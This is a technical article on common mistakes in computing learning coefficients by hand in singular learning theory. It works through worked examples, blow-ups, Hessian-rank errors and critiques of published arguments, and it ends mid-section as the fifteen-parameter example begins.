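# Common mistakes in computing learning coefficients by hand

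## What a learning coefficient is and how it is computed by hand

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a positive rational number that measures the complexity of a statistical model relative to the distribution that produced its data. Classical statistics measures complexity by half the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, gives a model with d parameters a penalty of (d/2) log n for n data points. This penalty is correct when the data determine every parameter, but too large when they don't. In a neural network, many settings of the weights compute the same function, so λ replaces d/2. It is never larger than d/2 and can be much smaller.

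The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, the theory behind λ, and set it out in his 2009 textbook, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. People entering AI alignment research meet the calculation because the theory covers neural networks. According to Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), researchers are now building a theoretical foundation for alignment on singular learning theory.

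### K, true parameters, regular and singular models

Take data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is also normal with variance 1, but its mean is μ(w), some function of a parameter w that the modeller chose. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution q to the model p at w is the average of log(q/p) over data from q. In this case log(q/p) = ((x − μ)² − x²)/2 = μ²/2 − xμ, and x averages to zero, so

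K(w) = μ(w)²/2.

For any model, K is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the true parameters, those where the model reproduces the true distribution.

The true parameters and the shape of K near them depend on μ. If μ(w) = w, then K = w²/2, the only true parameter is w = 0, and the second derivative of K there is 1. If μ(w) = w³, then K = w⁶/2, and w = 0 is still the only true parameter, but the second derivative there is 0. If there are two parameters and μ(a, b) = ab, then K = a²b²/2, and every point on either axis is a true parameter.

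A model is regular, for a given true distribution, if it has exactly one true parameter and the Hessian of K (the matrix of second derivatives) is invertible there. Otherwise it is singular. For example, μ = w gives a regular model, while μ = w³ and μ = ab give singular ones. Watanabe's 2024 review defines the terms this way. His textbook instead counts regular models as singular and calls the non-regular ones "strictly singular", according to a footnote in the public problem set *Singular learning theory*.

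The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution as well as the model. The cubic model, like the plain one, can express every normal distribution of variance 1. If the true mean is 8 instead of 0, the true parameter is w = 2 and K = (w³ − 8)²/2. The second derivative there is 144, so the same model is regular in this case.

### Three readings of λ

Put a prior density φ on the parameters, positive at the true ones, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set where K < ε. As ε goes to zero,

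V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The positive integer m is the multiplicity, and when m = 1 the logarithm disappears. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold of K, and they use the same exponent for a function f that takes negative values, with |f| in place of K.

The same pair (λ, m) comes out of the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

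The integral converges when the real part of z is positive. It extends to the rest of the complex plane except for poles, which all lie on the negative real axis. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is m. This is the convention in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which uses K^z. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) uses K^(−z), so the pole is at +λ and is the smallest.

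The statistical reading concerns the free energy, F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁|w)···p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw, which is minus the log of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. For large n,

F_n = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where L is the average of −log p(X_i|w₀) over the data at a true parameter w₀, and O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states it in this form, with θ for m. For a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the Bayesian information criterion.

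When K(w) = w^(2k) and the prior is uniform on [−1, 1], every description of λ can be checked directly. The set where K < ε is the interval |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), which has prior probability ε^(1/(2k)). The zeta function is ½∫|w|^(2kz) dw = 1/(2kz + 1), whose only pole, at z = −1/(2k), is simple. For the free energy, substituting w = n^(−1/(2k)) s shows that ∫ exp(−n w^(2k)) dw is n^(−1/(2k)) times a factor that tends to a constant, so minus its logarithm is (1/(2k)) log n + O(1). All three calculations give λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1.

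With ε = 10⁻⁶, the region where K < ε is one thousandth of the interval for K = w² and one tenth for K = w⁶. The factor ½ in w⁶/2 changes c but not λ, so the cubic model with true mean 0 has λ = 1/6, while the plain model has λ = 1/2. Their effective dimensions, 2λ, are 1/3 and 1. The Hessian of the cubic model has rank 0, which matches neither its λ nor its effective dimension. λ can be checked numerically from two volumes, as in Carroll (2023), *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, by dividing log(V(aε)/V(ε)) by log a for small ε. For K = w⁶, making ε 64 times larger doubles the volume, which gives λ = log 2/log 64 = 1/6.

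The readings agree because they are all transforms of V. If V′(t) is the derivative of the volume, then ζ(z) = ∫ t^z V′(t) dt and ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw = ∫ exp(−nt) V′(t) dt. If V(t) = t^λ up to t = 1, the first integral is λ/(z + λ), which has a pole at −λ, and the second behaves like a constant times n^(−λ) for large n. An extra factor (log 1/t)^(m−1) in V(t) raises the order of the pole to m and multiplies n^(−λ) by (log n)^(m−1). Lin does this for the whole expansion, including the coefficients.

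That calculus does not account for sampling noise, because the free energy depends on a random sample and K does not. A theorem of Watanabe's, whose proof is long, shows that the noise affects only the nL term and the bounded remainder. The integral ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw is therefore enough to find λ and m by hand.

### Sums over separate variables

Suppose K(x, y) = K₁(x) + K₂(y), where x and y are separate groups of parameters, neither K₁ nor K₂ is ever negative, and the prior is a product φ₁(x)φ₂(y). The exponential of a sum is a product, so

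∫∫ exp(−nK₁ − nK₂) φ₁φ₂ dx dy = ∫ exp(−nK₁) φ₁ dx · ∫ exp(−nK₂) φ₂ dy.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the right side into λ₁ log n − (m₁ − 1) log log n + λ₂ log n − (m₂ − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term. Matching coefficients gives λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m − 1 = (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1). Lin proves the rule this way.

For x² + y⁴ the rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and m = 1. For x₁² + … + x_d² it gives λ = d/2, which is the regular case. The multiplicities combine as m − 1 = (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1). For example, x² has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and y²z² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so x² + y²z² has λ = 1 and m = 2. Adding the multiplicities directly would incorrectly give m = 3.

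The rule needs both conditions. It fails if the variables overlap. For example, x² + x² has λ = 1/2, not 1. The condition that neither function is negative is easier to forget. Ganev's *Notes on flatness and the real log canonical threshold*, a draft marked version 0.1, omits it when remarking that thresholds add for sums of analytic functions in disjoint variables. But x and y each have threshold 1, and x + y also has threshold 1, not 2, since a rotation turns it into a multiple of one coordinate. The omission is harmless for learning coefficients, because K is never negative.

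If K = K₁(x)K₂(y), where x and y are separate variables, the zeta function splits into two factors, so λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, and m = m₁ + m₂ when λ₁ = λ₂.

### The procedure

Few K's arrive as a sum or product of pure powers. The usual route has five steps:

1. Replace K by a simpler function f with c₁f ≤ K ≤ c₂f near the true parameters, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.
2. Find the true parameters, that is, all the zeros of f.
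3. Change variables, by blow-ups where necessary, until f is in normal crossing form in every chart.
4. In each chart record the exponents 2k_j of K and the exponents h_j of the Jacobian factor.
5. Take the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all charts.

### Step 1 needs both bounds

If K ≤ c₂f, then every parameter with f < ε/c₂ also has K < ε, so the region where K < ε has at least as much volume as the region where f < ε/c₂. Rescaling ε by a constant does not change the exponent, so λ(K) ≤ λ(f). The bound K ≥ c₁f gives λ(K) ≥ λ(f) by the same argument. Both bounds are needed to conclude that K and f have the same λ and m.

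Suppose a coin lands heads with probability ½ + w³ under the model, and the true coin is fair. Then K = −½ log(1 − 4w⁶), which is awkward to integrate. But for |w| up to 0.7, K lies between 2w⁶ and 2.8w⁶, so λ = 1/6 by the one-variable result. A similar bound holds for any model with finitely many outcomes, each with positive true probability. Lin shows that near a true parameter, K lies between constant multiples of Σ(p_i(w) − q_i)², the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so λ can be computed from this sum without logarithms.

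Dropping a cross term from K can change λ. For a normal model with mean x − y² and true mean 0, K = (x − y²)² up to a factor of ½. Replacing x with s = x − y² and keeping y turns K into s², so λ = 1/2. This change of variables is smooth, has a smooth inverse and preserves area. Expanding K instead gives x² − 2xy² + y⁴. If we drop the cross term because squares usually dominate cross terms, we get x² + y⁴ and the wrong value, λ = 3/4.

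The upper bound holds everywhere, since (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives (x − y²)² ≤ 2(x² + y⁴). This implies λ ≤ 3/4, which is true but not sharp. The lower bound fails on the parabola x = y², where K is zero but x² + y⁴ = 2y⁴ is positive away from the origin. So no positive constant c₁ works in any neighbourhood of the origin.

On the square from −1 to 1 in both variables with ε = 10⁻⁴, the set K < ε is a strip of width 0.02 along the whole parabola, with area about 0.04. The set x² + y⁴ < ε is a small oval around the origin with area about 0.0035. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the strip has over a hundred times the area of the oval. The areas differ because dropping the cross term removes every true parameter on the parabola except the origin.

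Cross terms can sometimes be dropped without changing λ, though. Expanding x² + (y + x³)² gives the cross term 2x³y, and dropping it along with x⁶ leaves x² + y², which has λ = 1. For |x| ≤ 1 the original function lies between (x² + y²)/3 and 3(x² + y²), so its λ is also 1. This works because x and y are each combinations of x and y + x³ with smooth coefficients, and x and y + x³ are likewise combinations of x and y. Lin proves that two sums of squares related in this way always have the same λ and m. The single function x − y² and the pair x, y² are not related in this way.

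The Newton polygon, a popular shortcut for two variables, also gives the wrong value 3/4. Plot each monomial x^a y^b of K as the point (a, b), take the convex hull of everything above and to the right of these points, and find the point (δ, δ) where the diagonal enters the hull. The candidate for λ at the origin is 1/δ. For K = (x − y²)², the points (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4) lie on one line, which the diagonal meets at δ = 4/3, so the candidate is 3/4. In general, 1/δ is only an upper bound for λ.

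Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the test for whether to trust 1/δ: the polynomial formed by the terms along each edge must have no real root of multiplicity greater than δ. Here that polynomial is (1 − z)², which fails the test because its root has multiplicity 2, greater than 4/3. A substitution of the kind already used, x → x + y², fixes this by leaving only x², which gives δ = 2 and 1/δ = 1/2. Their algorithm finds such substitutions for any polynomial in two variables in finitely many steps. To their knowledge, it is the first deterministic algorithm to do so.

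### Step 2: all the true parameters

The local value of λ at a true parameter is the exponent obtained when the prior is confined to a small neighbourhood of that point, and it can differ from one true parameter to another. The learning coefficient of the model is the smallest local value, because the slowest-shrinking volume dominates as ε goes to zero. For K = w²(w − 1)⁴ the local value is 1/2 at w = 0 and 1/4 at w = 1, so λ = 1/4, and a calculation at w = 0 alone would overestimate it.

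With more parameters, the zeros form curves and surfaces, so nobody can check them point by point. Lin calls finding the point with the smallest local value a difficult problem. He conjectures that the minimum always occurs at a point where the lowest-degree term of K has the highest degree. Crossings and other degenerate points are therefore worth checking first, but the other zeros still need to be considered because this is only a conjecture.

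The boundary of the parameter space can also affect the learning coefficient. Lin integrates the function xy² over two triangles with a corner at the origin, and the threshold is 2/3 for the triangle 0 ≤ x ≤ y and 1/2 for the triangle 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The second triangle has an edge along the x-axis, where xy² vanishes to second order, while the first touches that axis only at the origin. So if a true parameter lies on the boundary of the allowed region (a mixing weight of exactly zero, say), the calculation has to include the inequalities that define the region.

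### Step 3: blow-ups and their charts

K is in normal crossing form near a point if it equals a positive function times a product of even powers of the coordinates, such as u²v⁴(1 + u²). Sometimes a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse puts K in this form, as when u = x − y² replaces x. Such a change never alters λ or m. The map w → w³ is smooth, but its inverse has infinite slope at 0, which is why the cubic model and the plain model can have different learning coefficients. Where curves of zeros touch one another, or too many of them cross at one point, no smooth change with a smooth inverse works, and a blow-up is needed.

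Blowing up the plane at the origin replaces that point with all the directions through it. Ganev constructs the new surface from pairs, each consisting of a point of the plane and a line through the origin that contains the point. A point other than the origin lies on exactly one such line, so it appears once and is unchanged. The origin lies on every such line, so it appears once per direction, and these copies form the exceptional set. Curves that pass through the origin in different directions now meet the exceptional set at different points, and a second blow-up can separate curves that still meet there.

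Calculating on this surface requires two coordinate charts, because no single chart covers it. Every line through the origin except the vertical one has a finite slope v = y/x, so the first chart is x = u, y = uv, which misses the vertical line. The second chart uses the inverse slope v = x/y, so x = uv and y = u. It includes the vertical line but misses the horizontal one. In both charts the exceptional set is u = 0, and areas transform by dx dy = |u| du dv. Leaving out the Jacobian factor |u| gives the wrong volume.

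In higher dimensions, the same construction replaces the set x₁ = … = x_r = 0 and takes r charts. *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities* (Fadinger-Held and Windisch, 2026) gives the Jacobian factor in the i-th chart as |x_i|^(r−1). Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that for every analytic K, some finite sequence of blow-ups brings K to normal crossing form, if one allows centres more general than these flat ones. The theorem does not guarantee a short sequence, which is why hand calculation is limited to small examples and researchers estimate λ for real networks by sampling.

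### Steps 4 and 5: reading off the exponents

Suppose that in some chart K = a(u) u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d) with a(u) positive, and that the prior times the Jacobian factor is b(u)|u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d)| with b(u) positive. Usually the h_j come from the blow-ups alone, but a prior that vanishes at a true parameter adds to them as well. The positive functions a and b do not move the leading pole of the zeta function, so the integral over the chart reduces to a product of one-variable integrals

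∫₀¹ u_j^(2k_j z + h_j) du_j = 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1).

Each factor with k_j > 0 has a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). A coordinate with k_j = 0 contributes no pole, so Watanabe sets its ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) to infinity, which excludes it from the minimum. The smallest ratio gives the largest pole and is the chart's λ. The chart's m is the number of coordinates that attain this smallest ratio, since their poles coincide and raise the order. Over all charts, λ is the smallest chart value, and m is the largest value among the charts that attain it.

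For example, K = u⁶v² with Jacobian factor u² gives (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2 for u and (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 for v, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When several charts together cover the neighbourhood, their volumes add, and the term with the smallest λ dominates the sum.

### Where the mistakes enter

Taking the rank of the Hessian as the effective dimension is a mistake at step 1, because it replaces K by its quadratic part without checking the bounds. Counting free directions, in which a parameter can move without changing the model, skips from step 2 to an answer. Missing a chart and stopping the blow-ups too early are mistakes at step 3. So is using the complex threshold, a value from algebraic geometry that allows for complex zeros of K. Leaving out the Jacobian factor is a mistake at step 4. So is gaining or losing a factor of two, which happens when the recorded exponents are those of the square root of K,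 or when a source defines its threshold using the square root. Misreading the minimum and the multiplicity is a mistake at step 5. Confusing λ with the singular fluctuation, a second constant of the theory, happens after the calculation, which may itself be correct.

The record of these mistakes is a thin and uneven mix of forum threads, published exercises and course notes. Some of it is indirect, because exercise writers anticipate errors. In Problem 4 of *Singular learning theory*, for instance, the reader drops a redundant parameter and applies the regular formula to what is left, which gives the right answer for that model. The reader is then asked why this strategy fails for singular models in general. Such a question shows what its writer expected learners to get wrong, but not whether they do.

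A web search and a search of preprints found no count of how often learners make these mistakes, so there is no basis for calling one more common than another. The closest work found is a paper by Fadinger-Held and Windisch, which uses λ and m to measure how bad a schoolbook error is, rather than studying mistakes in computing them. For the belief that (x + y)² equals x² + y², the error is 2xy, which has threshold λ = 1 and multiplicity m = 2 near the origin.

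## Taking the rank of the Hessian as the effective dimension

In a regular model with d parameters, K curves upward in all d directions at its true parameter, and λ = d/2. A common mistake with singular models is to count only the directions in which K curves at a true parameter. That count is the rank r of the Hessian of K there, which gives an effective dimension of r and λ = r/2. This assumes that parameters missing from the quadratic part of K contribute nothing to λ.

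Many texts instead use the Fisher information matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to the parameters. At a true parameter it equals the Hessian of K, so the two have the same rank. The model's distribution does not change to first order along a direction in the null space, and the mistake is to conclude that it does not change at all.

### When the rank is right

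Suppose K = x₁² + … + x_r² near a true parameter, so the other d − r parameters do not appear in K. Those parameters contribute only a constant factor to the volume, so the sum rule gives λ = r/2. Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls this case minimally singular. One can drop the d − r parameters and use the Bayesian information criterion with r in place of d.

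Linear regression with redundant features is a common example where λ is half the rank of the Hessian. When the prediction is linear in the weights and the noise is Gaussian, K is exactly a quadratic form in w − w₀. With five features that span only a three-dimensional space, the Hessian has rank 3 and λ = 3/2, while the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion is (5/2) log n. Rao, in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studies linear-Gaussian models whose marginal likelihood has a closed form, and proves that λ = r/2 in rank-r regression. Rao also treats a dictionary model, which builds its predictions from a set of vectors. Adding vectors that don't enlarge the span does not change the leading term of the log evidence, but it increases the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion.

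The condition applies to all of K, not only to the quadratic part of its Taylor expansion, because that part is a sum of r squares in suitable coordinates whenever the Hessian has rank r.

### Four functions and their ranks

The function K = x²y² belongs, up to a factor of ½, to the normal model with mean xy and true mean 0. Its second derivatives 2y², 2x² and 4xy all vanish at the origin, so the Hessian has rank 0 there and this method gives λ = 0. Carroll works through this example and calls the result "ridiculous", because a model with zero effective dimensions should have K identically zero.

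If λ were 0, the set where K < ε would keep a fixed share of the prior as ε shrinks to 0, which happens only if K vanishes on a region of positive volume. For K = x²y² with a uniform prior on [−1, 1]², the share is s(1 + log(1/s)), where s = √ε. It falls from about 0.0079 at ε = 10⁻⁶ to 0.0010 at ε = 10⁻⁸. K is already in normal crossing form, and both coordinates have ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2.

A nonzero rank can mislead in the same way. Consider a two-dimensional normal model with identity covariance, true mean (0, 0) and model mean (x, y²). Up to the factor ½, K = x² + y⁴. If the model mean is (x, y³) instead, K = x² + y⁶. Both Hessians at the origin are diag(2, 0), the same as for K = x² with y unused. The sum rule gave a learning coefficient of 3/4 for x² + y⁴, and it gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for x² + y⁶.

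| K | Rank at the origin | Guess r/2 | λ | Effective dimension 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² (y unused) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| x² + y⁶ | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| x²y² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

When ε becomes 4096 times smaller, the area where K < ε shrinks by a factor of 64 for K = x², 512 for K = x² + y⁴ and 256 for K = x² + y⁶. A calculation that uses only the Hessian gives 64 for all three.

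Taking the rank of the Hessian as the effective dimension also affects model selection. For x² + y⁴ and a million data points, log n is about 13.8, so the penalty λ log n is about 10.4. Using the rank as the dimension gives 6.9, which is too small, while the Bayesian information criterion uses the parameter count and gives 13.8, which is too large by the same amount.

In Problem 15 of his problem set *Singular learning theory*, Zach Furman introduces the rank of the Fisher matrix as the naive way to measure how singular a model is, then asks for two models with the same rank at the true parameter but different learning coefficients. His hint is to modify the normal model with mean w³. One answer is to replace w³ with w⁵ and keep the true mean at 0. Then K is w⁶/2 for the first model and w¹⁰/2 for the second, and both have rank 0, but λ is 1/6 for the first and 1/10 for the second. Furman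 also asks what information λ gives that the rank doesn't. In these models, λ gives the order at which the distribution starts to change, while the rank shows only whether that order is one.

The cubic model also shows why dropping redundant parameters fails in general, which Furman asks about in Problem 4. The model has no redundant parameters, because every change in w changes the distribution, yet the Hessian has a null direction at w = 0.

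### A mixture model with rank 1

These polynomials may look contrived, but ordinary models produce them. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, mixes two binomial distributions in equal parts. Each describes the number of heads in two tosses of a coin, one coin with heads probability ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and the other with ½ + θ₂. The truth is a single fair coin, which the model reproduces at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The expansion there is

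K = θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ + 8θ₁²θ₂² − 16θ₁θ₂³ + …

The Hessian has rank 1 because K has no quadratic term in θ₂. When θ₁ = 0, raising θ₂ makes one coin more likely to land heads and the other less likely by the same amount, so the average chance of heads stays at ½. But two coins that differ produce more double heads and double tails than two fair ones, and this excess grows like θ₂². K is roughly quadratic in the change in the probabilities, so it grows like θ₂⁴. This gives λ = 3/4, the same as for x² + y⁴.

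Kurumadani's general formula is a corrected version of the rank count. Suppose r parameters change the log-likelihood to first order, independently of one another, while the other d − r first change it at order k. (Kurumadani writes m for this order, which would clash with the multiplicity.) Suppose also that the order-k change is nonzero in every direction of those d − r parameters, and linearly independent of the first-order changes. Then

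λ = ½ (r + (d − r)/k),

with multiplicity 1. Each ordinary parameter counts as one, and each degenerate parameter counts as 1/k. In the mixture k = 2, which gives ½(1 + ½) = 3/4, and the normal model with mean (x, y³) has k = 3, which gives 2/3. The independence condition does real work. It forces the true parameter to be isolated, so the formula doesn't apply to x²y², whose true parameters fill two lines.

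### The rank as a lower bound

The rank r of the Hessian does give a lower bound on λ, namely r/2. The proof separates K into r squares and a remainder that involves only the other variables.

We can move the true parameter to the origin and choose linear coordinates in which K = |x|² plus terms of third order and higher. Here x stands for the r coordinates in which K has a nonzero second derivative at the origin, and y for the other d − r.

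1. Hold y fixed near 0. As a function of x, K is close to a round bowl, so it has exactly one minimum near the origin. Call it x = h(y). The implicit function theorem shows that h is a smooth function of y.
2. Let g(y) = K(h(y), y), the lowest value K reaches for that y. Since K is never negative, neither is g.
3. Let z = x − h(y). For fixed y, the difference K − g(y) is zero at z = 0, and so is its gradient in z. Taylor's theorem then gives K − g(y) = zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends smoothly on z and y and equals the identity at the origin.
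4. Let u = Q^(1/2) z. Then K = u₁² + … + u_r² + g(y).

The change from (x, y) to (u, y) is smooth near the origin and so is its inverse, so it alters neither λ nor m. The sum rule now gives

λ = r/2 + λ(g),

where λ(g) is the threshold of g at y = 0. If g is identically zero near the origin, it contributes nothing and λ = r/2. Otherwise λ(g) is positive and λ is strictly larger than r/2. The rank count is therefore right at a true parameter exactly when the remainder vanishes.

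The remainder is the minimum of K over x, and setting x = 0 instead can give the wrong λ. For example, if K = x² − 2xy² + cy⁴ with c ≥ 1, setting x = 0 leaves cy⁴, which suggests λ = 3/4 for every c. But K = (x − y²)² + (c − 1)y⁴, so h(y) = y² and g(y) = (c − 1)y⁴. For c > 1, λ is indeed 3/4. For c = 1, which is the parabola example, the remainder vanishes and λ = 1/2, so the rank count is correct only in that case. In the binomial mixture, the minimizing θ₁ is about 8θ₂³ rather than 0, which changes K only at sixth order. The remainder still begins with 8θ₂⁴, so λ is still 3/4.

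Mathematicians call the decomposition the splitting lemma. Furman sets the lower bound, r ≤ 2λ, as the second part of Problem 15 and marks it "Hard". Muta and Imaizumi (2026) use the splitting lemma to prove it under broader conditions in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. They replace K with the expected loss of any model whose loss is analytic in the parameters, and show that the bound holds at every local minimum of that loss, including minima where the model fails to match the data.

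At such minima the Hessian and the Fisher matrix can have different ranks, so it matters which one is used. In Problem 16 Furman asks the reader to prove that the Hessian of the expected loss equals the Fisher matrix when the model matches the truth, which is correct. He then asks for a proof that, even without this assumption, every null direction of the Fisher matrix is a null direction of the Hessian, which is false. Take a normal model with variance 1 and mean w², and let the true mean be −1. At w = 0 the distribution doesn't change to first order, so the Fisher matrix is 0 and has rank 0. Half the expected squared error is 1 + w² + w⁴/2, which has its minimum at w = 0 and second derivative 2 there, so the Hessian has rank 1. The excess loss w² + w⁴/2 has λ = 1/2, which is half the rank of the Hessian.

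### Bounds from above

The splitting also limits how far λ can exceed r/2. The remainder g has no quadratic terms, and it can't have cubic ones either, because a cubic changes sign when y becomes −y and g is never negative. So g ≤ C|y|⁴ for some constant C. The set where g < ε then contains a ball of radius (ε/C)^(1/4) in d − r dimensions, which gives λ(g) ≤ (d − r)/4. Altogether,

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

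With 100 parameters and a Hessian of rank 10, λ is at least 5 and at most 27.5. A loss that is the sum of the squares of ten parameters has λ = 5, and adding the fourth powers of the other ninety raises it to 27.5. The interval is narrow only when the Hessian has few null directions, which is seldom true of the large networks for which people need λ.

The set of true parameters often gives a better bound. Suppose this set is a smooth surface near some true parameter, and let c be its codimension, the number of parameters minus the dimension of the surface. Choose coordinates (s, t) in which the surface is s = 0, with c coordinates in s. K is zero on the surface and never negative, so its gradient is zero there, and K ≤ C|s|² nearby for some constant C. The set where K < ε therefore contains a tube of radius √(ε/C) around the surface, with volume proportional to ε^(c/2). So the local value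 of λ is at most c/2, and so is the learning coefficient of the model.

Directions along the surface are null directions of the Hessian, so r ≤ c at every such point. If r = c, the lower and upper bounds are equal and the local value is exactly r/2. Comparing the rank with the codimension of the set of true parameters therefore tests the rank count. For x² + y⁴ the only true parameter is the origin, so c = 2 while r = 1, and the test fails. For x²y² at the point (1, 0), both numbers are 1 and the local value is 1/2. At the origin, where the two lines cross, the set isn't smooth and the test doesn't apply.

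*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a formula for the threshold at many smooth points of the true set, including points where K rises more slowly than quadratically away from the set. Each value is an upper bound for the learning coefficient. Kurumadani applies the formula to a binomial mixture and to a case of reduced-rank regression (a linear network with a bottleneck). The regression value agrees with earlier work.

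In a small linear network, the rank of the Hessian can vary from one true parameter to another. Let the network compute BAx, where A and B are 2 × 2 matrices with eight weights in total, and let the true map be zero. The true parameters are the pairs with BA = 0. At A = B = 0 the Hessian has rank 0. If A = 0, the Hessian has rank 4 when B is invertible and rank 2 when B has rank 1. If A and B both have rank 1, the set of true parameters is locally smooth with codimension 3 and the Hessian has rank 3, so the local learning coefficient is 3/2.

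Half the rank thus takes the values 0, 1, 3/2 and 2 in one model. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived a formula for such networks in 2005, cited in Problem 8 of Furman's set, and it gives λ = 3/2 for this network. So the all-zero weights, where the Hessian has the lowest rank, don't lower λ below its value at the smooth points.

### Where two valleys cross

The same count appears in Skalse (2023). *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. In a summary of the theory that he labels very rough, Skalse writes that a network with ten parameters and a one-dimensional valley along which its function stays the same has an effective parameter dimension of 9. If two such valleys intersect, he puts the dimension at the intersection at 8, since one can move in two directions there without changing the function.

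To test the claim, take

K = u²v² + z₁² + … + z₈².

The function K = u²v² + w₁² + … + w₈² has ten parameters, and its true parameters are the u-axis and the v-axis, which cross at the origin. At a point on the u-axis away from the origin, u² is a positive factor, so K behaves like v² plus eight squares. The Hessian has rank 9 there and λ = 9/2, so the effective dimension is 9, as Skalse says.

At the crossing, u²v² contributes 1/2 to λ and the eight squares contribute 4, so λ is again 9/2 and the effective dimension is again 9. Only the multiplicity changes, from 1 to 2, which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume. The rank falls to 8, so Skalse's arithmetic is correct for the rank but not for the effective dimension.

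From the crossing at the origin, one can move along u or along v without raising K, but after a move along u, any move along v raises K. If these directions were independent, the whole (u, v) plane would consist of true parameters, and the effective dimension really would be 8.

A crossing can lower the effective dimension in other examples, but never to 8 if K has nonzero curvature in the other eight directions. K then splits into eight squares plus a remainder g(u, v). The true parameters form two lines rather than a plane, so g isn't identically zero and the effective dimension 2λ is greater than 8. For example, g = u²v²(u² + v²) has the same two valleys. Doubling u and v multiplies g by 64 and areas by 4, and the region g < 1 has finite area, so the area of the region g < ε is proportional to ε^(1/3). The effective dimension is therefore 8 + 2/3 at the crossing, compared with 9 along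 either valley. Skalse was right that a crossing can make the model simpler, but the size of the drop depends on K, not on the number of valleys.

A reply under Carroll's post warns against inferring λ from a drawing of the zero set. It compares xy with x²y², which vanish on the same two lines but behave differently near them. The reply notes that xy takes negative values and so can't be a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The functions u²v² and u²v²(u² + v²) make the same point and are both nonnegative.

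One comment under Skalse's post describes λ in a way that avoids the counting error. It treats λ as a measure of how many more bits it takes to specify a parameter with a slightly smaller K, given one that is already nearly true. Since the volume shrinks like ε^λ, halving ε takes about λ more bits. In the ten-parameter example this is 4.5 bits on a valley, and at the crossing it approaches 4.5 as ε shrinks. Using the rank would give 4 at the crossing. Skalse replied that he thinks of λ as a kind of local flatness measure, which is fair if flatness includes how K grows beyond second order.

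### Rank and dimension counts in recent work

Muta and Imaizumi describe the Hessian rank as an "intuitively reasonable" measure of effective dimension, since it counts the directions in which the loss changes substantially. They also note that it bounds David MacKay's older measure, the sum of h/(h + ε) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian, for a fixed ε > 0. Their theorem uses λ to bound the rank, so a small λ forces a small rank, but a small rank does not force a small λ. For example, when K = y₁⁴ + … + y_d⁴, the rank and MacKay's measure are both 0, while the effective dimension is d/2.

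*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) does calculate λ by counting. The paper studies the sudden jump from memorizing to generalizing that some networks make late in training, and it takes λ to be half the local number of identifiable dimensions. It justifies this at smooth points where the quadratic expansion is non-degenerate, which is the case r = c, where the two bounds meet. The formula wouldn't carry over to a point where solution sets cross, or where K is flatter than quadratic across the valley.

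For polynomial networks, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* proves that λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group, with multiplicity one. The theorem requires that all the real parameters representing the function be "good" in a technical sense. For example, take the model with mean ab and true mean 1. Multiplying a by t and dividing b by t leaves the mean unchanged, so the symmetry group has dimension 1 and the formula gives (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. The Hessian of (ab − 1)²/2 has rank 1 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so half the rank is also 1/2.

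Kurumadani (2026) derives an upper bound for the learning coefficient λ at singular points of three-layer networks with general analytic activation functions. The bound can be interpreted as a counting rule with budget and supply-and-demand constraints, and the rank of the Fisher matrix is only one of the quantities in it. For networks with a single input, the bound equals the known learning coefficient.

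## Counting free directions in a fifteen-parameter polynomial model

Skalse's remark about intersecting valleys leads up to the main example in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He is attacking the argument that a Bayesian learner favours parameters with low λ as data accumulate, that low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalize well. His example is a model that meets the theory's assumptions but, he concludes from counting directions, has its lowest λ at a complicated function.

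The model has fifteen parameters and produces polynomials of degree four:

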